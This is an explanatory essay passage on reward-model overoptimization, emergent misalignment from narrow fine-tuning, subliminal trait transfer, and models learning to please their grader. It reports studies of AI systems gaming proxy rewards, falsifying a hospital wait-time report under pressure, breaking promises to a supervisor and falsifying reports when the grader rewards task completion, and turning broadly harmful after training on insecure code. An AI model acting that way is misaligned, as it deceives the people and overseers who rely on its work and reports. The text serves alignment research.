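The reward is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, on which C scores very well. On the original model's outputs, this reward looks excellent. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it correctly ranks two different outputs drawn at random about 92% of the time. It misranks only pairs that include C, which the original model rarely produces.

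Now suppose that developers train the model on this reward with a penalty for moving away from the original. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives the formula for the best possible result. The new probability of each output is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β), so a smaller β means stronger optimization. Applying it to the three outputs gives these results:

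| Strength of optimization (1/β) | Share of output C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.639 | 0.43 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. When B has almost disappeared, the only way to increase the reward is to replace A with C. The reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress, even though quality falls below its starting point.

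### Measuring overoptimization

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called reward-model overoptimization. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the experiment, they optimized against one reward model, the proxy, while a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. This let them measure "true" quality as often as they liked without paying anyone. With more optimization, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. The curves were regular enough to fit with formulas, which differed by optimization method.

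*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that because the gold standard was itself a model, the results may not carry over exactly to real systems. People notice some things that a fixed model misses, and they can change their minds or be fooled.

The effect of optimization on quality depends on whether the reward's errors favor the kinds of outputs that optimization produces. Quality doesn't always peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output, which does no harm because the ranking stays the same. Other errors can make quality fall immediately, or fall first and then improve.

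*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that how well training goes depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best answers rather than its average accuracy. An ordinary test set may contain few such answers. In the example with three outputs, the reward would be safe if it ranked A above C, even if it made many more mistakes about poor outputs.

### Reward models today

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization also affects direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality declines in a similar way as the model moves further from its starting point. Retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

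*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case involving a model for legal reasoning. Its proxy reward climbed during training, while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four changed in the other direction. The answers also became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early, as tests on a separate set of 84 questions show:

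| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

This is only one model, and proxies other than classifiers trained on human labels can go wrong in the same way. But it shows how convincing the result can look. The model's score for how confident and lawyerly its answers seemed rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to the maximum.

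The same thing can happen without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 experiment by Wahi in which changing a model's instructions raised its score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started imitating the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

The researchers could detect these failures because they had a separate measure of success. Someone can look up the answers to legal questions, but there is no comparable way to check judgments about kindness or a satisfying life. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends regularly checking whether a reward still ranks outputs, including new ones, the way independent judges do. If that agreement weakens while the average reward rises, developers have less reason to trust the reward. The judges would need more time or knowledge than the original labelers,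 or they might approve of the same shortcuts.

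## Does a model trained on labels take on the values behind them?

A spam filter can estimate a 97% chance that a user will report a message as junk without disliking the message. The filter would be just as useful to a spammer who wanted to reword the message until the estimate fell to 2%. Knowledge of what people object to can be used to respect their wishes or to get around them.

A language model's behavior can show whether it has taken on anyone's values, because it gives advice, runs programs and reports on its own work, whereas a spam filter makes no choices that could show this.

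### Did GPT-4 make values easier to specify?

Language models often make sensible moral judgments. Barnett (2023) argued in the forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make some AI safety researchers more optimistic. The post challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

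Barnett claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes are good or bad nearly as reliably as an ordinary person. Programmers could then use its answers as a "human value function", which MIRI's researchers had said would be hard to specify. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He did claim more than that it understood them, since an AI could understand people's values and still lie about them or stay silent.

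Barnett supports this account with their own statements. Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed a scene in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail dramatically at such tasks, because they usually do what people mean.

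Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He considers accurate prediction straightforward in theory and sees the difficulty in shaping a machine's preferences. In his view, human values are harder to instill than a single simple goal because all of their complexity has to get into those preferences.

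MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports Yudkowsky's reply. It warns that working out the intended goals is not enough, because a system "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". But the same passage calls it implausible that anyone could write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. MIRI's researchers evidently saw both specifying values and getting a system to pursue them as problems. Barnett is right about that, but it doesn't show that they expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

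The more important disagreement is whether GPT-4's judgment helps get a machine to act on human values. One commenter summarized Barnett's position as saying that a short instruction, in effect "call GPT and ask it what's good", can now point to human values. Another replied that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. People with decent moral judgment have always been available, but that doesn't make a machine follow their advice. Others objected that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while developers could build a system that consults a language model about every decision. That is an advantage, but the system still has to act on the answers.

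Barnett's argument also has a gap concerning specification. The post describes the goal partly as a function that a machine can optimize safely. The failures of reward models show that sensible answers to ordinary questions don't establish that a function is safe to optimize.

### How would anyone know that a model is only predicting?

One commenter asked Yudkowsky's side what evidence showed that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. One reply was that "predictor" literally describes what the model does, since it outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. But a system with goals of its own could produce the same probabilities, so this form of output can't show whether GPT-4 shares human preferences.

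Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful systems care robustly, without competing goals, in new situations and under much stronger optimization. Kovarik would have become more optimistic if developers could make models resistant to jailbreaks without separate filters. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might only predict morality, but finds it more plausible that the model's good behavior generalizes naturally.

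These positions make different predictions about what a model does when acting on its own judgment has a downside. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Principled Under Pressure* with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in the administration office of a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model first judges what Dana should do. In a separate conversation, it takes Dana's role and chooses from the same options.

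OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When it acted as Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the screening, it took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five, and less often when the scenario contained no pressure.

Part of this gap may arise because the model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. Reasoning about the stakes before acting moved its choices back toward its judgments. But a lack of written reasoning can't easily explain why removing the pressure also helped, since the answer format stayed the same.

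Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap. The test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same original Llama weights. Whether a model acts on its moral judgments therefore depends on its later training as well as its initial training on text. Developers use most of their labels and example answers in that later training.

### Insecure code and bad taste

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can also change behavior that those examples never mention. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, written in answer to programming requests. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions too, most noticeably GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

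In the control experiments, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused the effect, so the flawed code alone can't be responsible. The models' behavior changed only when the examples resembled a programmer secretly giving a customer dangerous code, which is bad behavior in a way that a teacher showing the same code to a class is not.

Researchers at OpenAI found the same pattern outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. Good advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

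Even training on harmless opinions can make a model misaligned. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that misaligned models tend to express unpopular tastes, and tested whether training on unpopular tastes would cause misalignment. The training examples were open-ended questions about music, architecture and similar subjects, with answers that expressed tastes most people don't share. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the original study. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully in the same contexts, had a much smaller effect. The result also held for a Qwen model, and when the answers expressed unpopular tastes mildly and explained them at length.

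One reader suggested that the model may have learned to say unpopular things rather than evil ones. Questions whose popular answer is harmful would distinguish the two, but the experiment didn't include any. Either way, the model did not acquire the values of anyone behind the data, since Woodruff picked some unpopular tastes and had another language model write more examples without telling it to be harmful.

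### Training on wrong answers

Wrong answers to factual questions are closer to ordinary mislabeled data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from nearly correct to nonsensical, and used correct answers as a control. Training on the mildest mathematical errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the worst led to misaligned answers on more than 60%. The model lost little of its general ability.

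After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned the correct ones a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment, because the model learns to assert things it still represents as false.

Researchers tested the idea by teaching the model one false fact at a time. One version of the training data came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. For 11 of 12 facts, the story version caused less misalignment. Among models trained on the first version, the more strongly a model still represented the truth, the more misaligned it was (a correlation of 0.96).

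This is good evidence for the explanation, though the correlation is based on only 12 facts, and the two kinds of examples also differed in wording. A trace of deceit in the instructed answers could have contributed. It would be hard to spot, because a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

The finding doesn't imply that ImageNet's wrong labels gave classifiers bad values, because most of those classifiers had no earlier knowledge for the labels to contradict and could only name objects. The situation is different when a language model already knows a great deal and its training data contradicts that knowledge.

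### Why does narrow training spread?

Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. A leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from human writing, and that training on bad examples makes them more likely to imitate villains. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found patterns of internal activity that grew stronger during such training. Strengthening these patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them removed nearly all misalignment from misaligned models. The web pages most closely associated with these patterns contained stories about villains and domination.

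*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why a model would learn to behave badly in general rather than on just one task. A model can learn the narrow behavior, but the general version is more stable and more efficient, so training tends to produce it. Developers therefore can't assume that what a model learns will be limited to the subject of its training examples. Experts surveyed before the original result became known failed to predict it.

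Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation based on characters. They found that questions drew more evil answers when the model's representations of them were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They also found no general direction toward misalignment that carried over from one model to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning partly erases earlier safety training, which lets patterns from the text the model was originally trained on resurface. Forgetting could explain some of the effect, but it doesn't easily explain why equally narrow training on good answers, used as a control, did not cause it.

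The effect is also far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs. Both had more than 200 billion weights. The models learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem. Woodruff and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found strong effects in much smaller models, which suggests that the size threshold depends on the data. Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

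Good behavior may also generalize from one topic to another. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment for a Harvard course in which training on good answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy. The result is preliminary, but value learning from examples would need this kind of generalization.

### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

In the experiments on code and taste, a person reading the examples could at least see what they had in common. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that appears to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

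1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random numbers.
2. A filter removes anything except numbers and the separators between them.
3. A "student" model trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this kind of shift consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a smaller Qwen model.

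When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, they found the effect, but it was fragile. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same standing instructions. When they removed the instructions for the test, the share was only about 13%.

The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. It was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained the whole model. They therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. They couldn't check this for OpenAI's models, where the effect had been most reliable, because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

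### Can labels alone carry a trait?

The teacher wrote the number lists, so each example contained many of the teacher's choices, far more than a label does. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote the number lists instead, and a second model, the judge, marked which ones it preferred. The judge was instructed to love a particular animal. The student saw only its own lists and the judge's binary choices.

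Training on these choices moved the student toward the judge's animal. Reversing the labels moved it away, which is good evidence that the labels caused the change. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. The student and the judge were also copies of the same model.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) replaced the choices with scores, which they used as the reward in reinforcement learning. They ran 48 versions of the experiment, of which 46 were usable, and found transfer in 17. The changes were small, typically altering the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models.

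Kim and Choi also found that the bias a judge passes to a student may not reflect a preference. When they told a judge to hate an animal instead of loving it, the judge still favored mostly the same numbers. Most of the bias seems to have come merely from having the animal's name in the instructions. They conclude that whether a judge has a preference and whether that preference reaches the student are separate questions.

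Human annotators differ from the student even more than a judge from another model family does, so their private tastes probably don't pass to a classifier in this way. The risk is greater when developers use language models to label data for models of the same family, which is now cheap.

None of these experiments tested ordinary classification. The animal judges chose between meaningless lists, and the models trained on bad code or false facts learned from complete written answers. A comment classifier built from scratch has no human characters to imitate and can't give advice at all. But developers can also fine-tune a language model to answer "toxic" or "not toxic", and that model keeps its other abilities, including giving advice.

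A direct test could use labels like those Sap and colleagues collected. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a language model to label the same comments, one with labels from people who consider hate speech very harmful and the other with labels from strong defenders of offensive speech. They would then ask both copies for advice about unrelated matters. If the second copy began to defend free expression more generally, it would have picked up some of the annotators' outlook from their labels. If it became deceitful, it would have generalized from labels that it represents as wrong, and the annotators' values would not explain the change. If neither copy changed outside the task, each would have learned only to predict how its group labels comments.

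### Following the grader

A model can also learn to produce whatever its training rewards without adopting the purpose behind those rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Its answers looked right as long as the hospital predicted the disease. Similarly, when the grader (the automated process that scores a language model's work) rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to help its users.

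To separate the two aims, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader favored one style of programming and users favored another. The other set reversed the two. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers checked whose preference each one followed. They changed both preferences because, if only the grader's had changed, a helpful model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing.

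They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

They then compared four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader and less with users or developers. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

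The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
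| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when the grader wanted honesty, so an ordinary test could have made it look very honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had a similar result.

The study did not test the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was weaker on some programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the later versions had learned the documents better and concluded that this did not explain the trend, but they couldn't rule out every difference between the sets of documents as a cause.

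The result is at most suggestive for supervised labels. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn more reward by attending to the grader in one task after another. A supervised classifier may learn the annotators' habits, as ImageNet's classifiers did, but it cannot discover that breaking a promise raises its score. The researchers also followed only one reinforcement learning run and did not compare it with an equal amount of supervised training.

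For one part of the study, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to make their user-pleasing, grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, training them on examples of a model reasoning and acting on behalf of one party. This changed whose preferences the models followed on new tasks. Supervised examples can therefore give a model something like an aim, at least when they show someone pursuing it. A one-word label such as "toxic" shows only the verdict, and a model could give that label because it cares about the person insulted or because it expects an annotator to give it.
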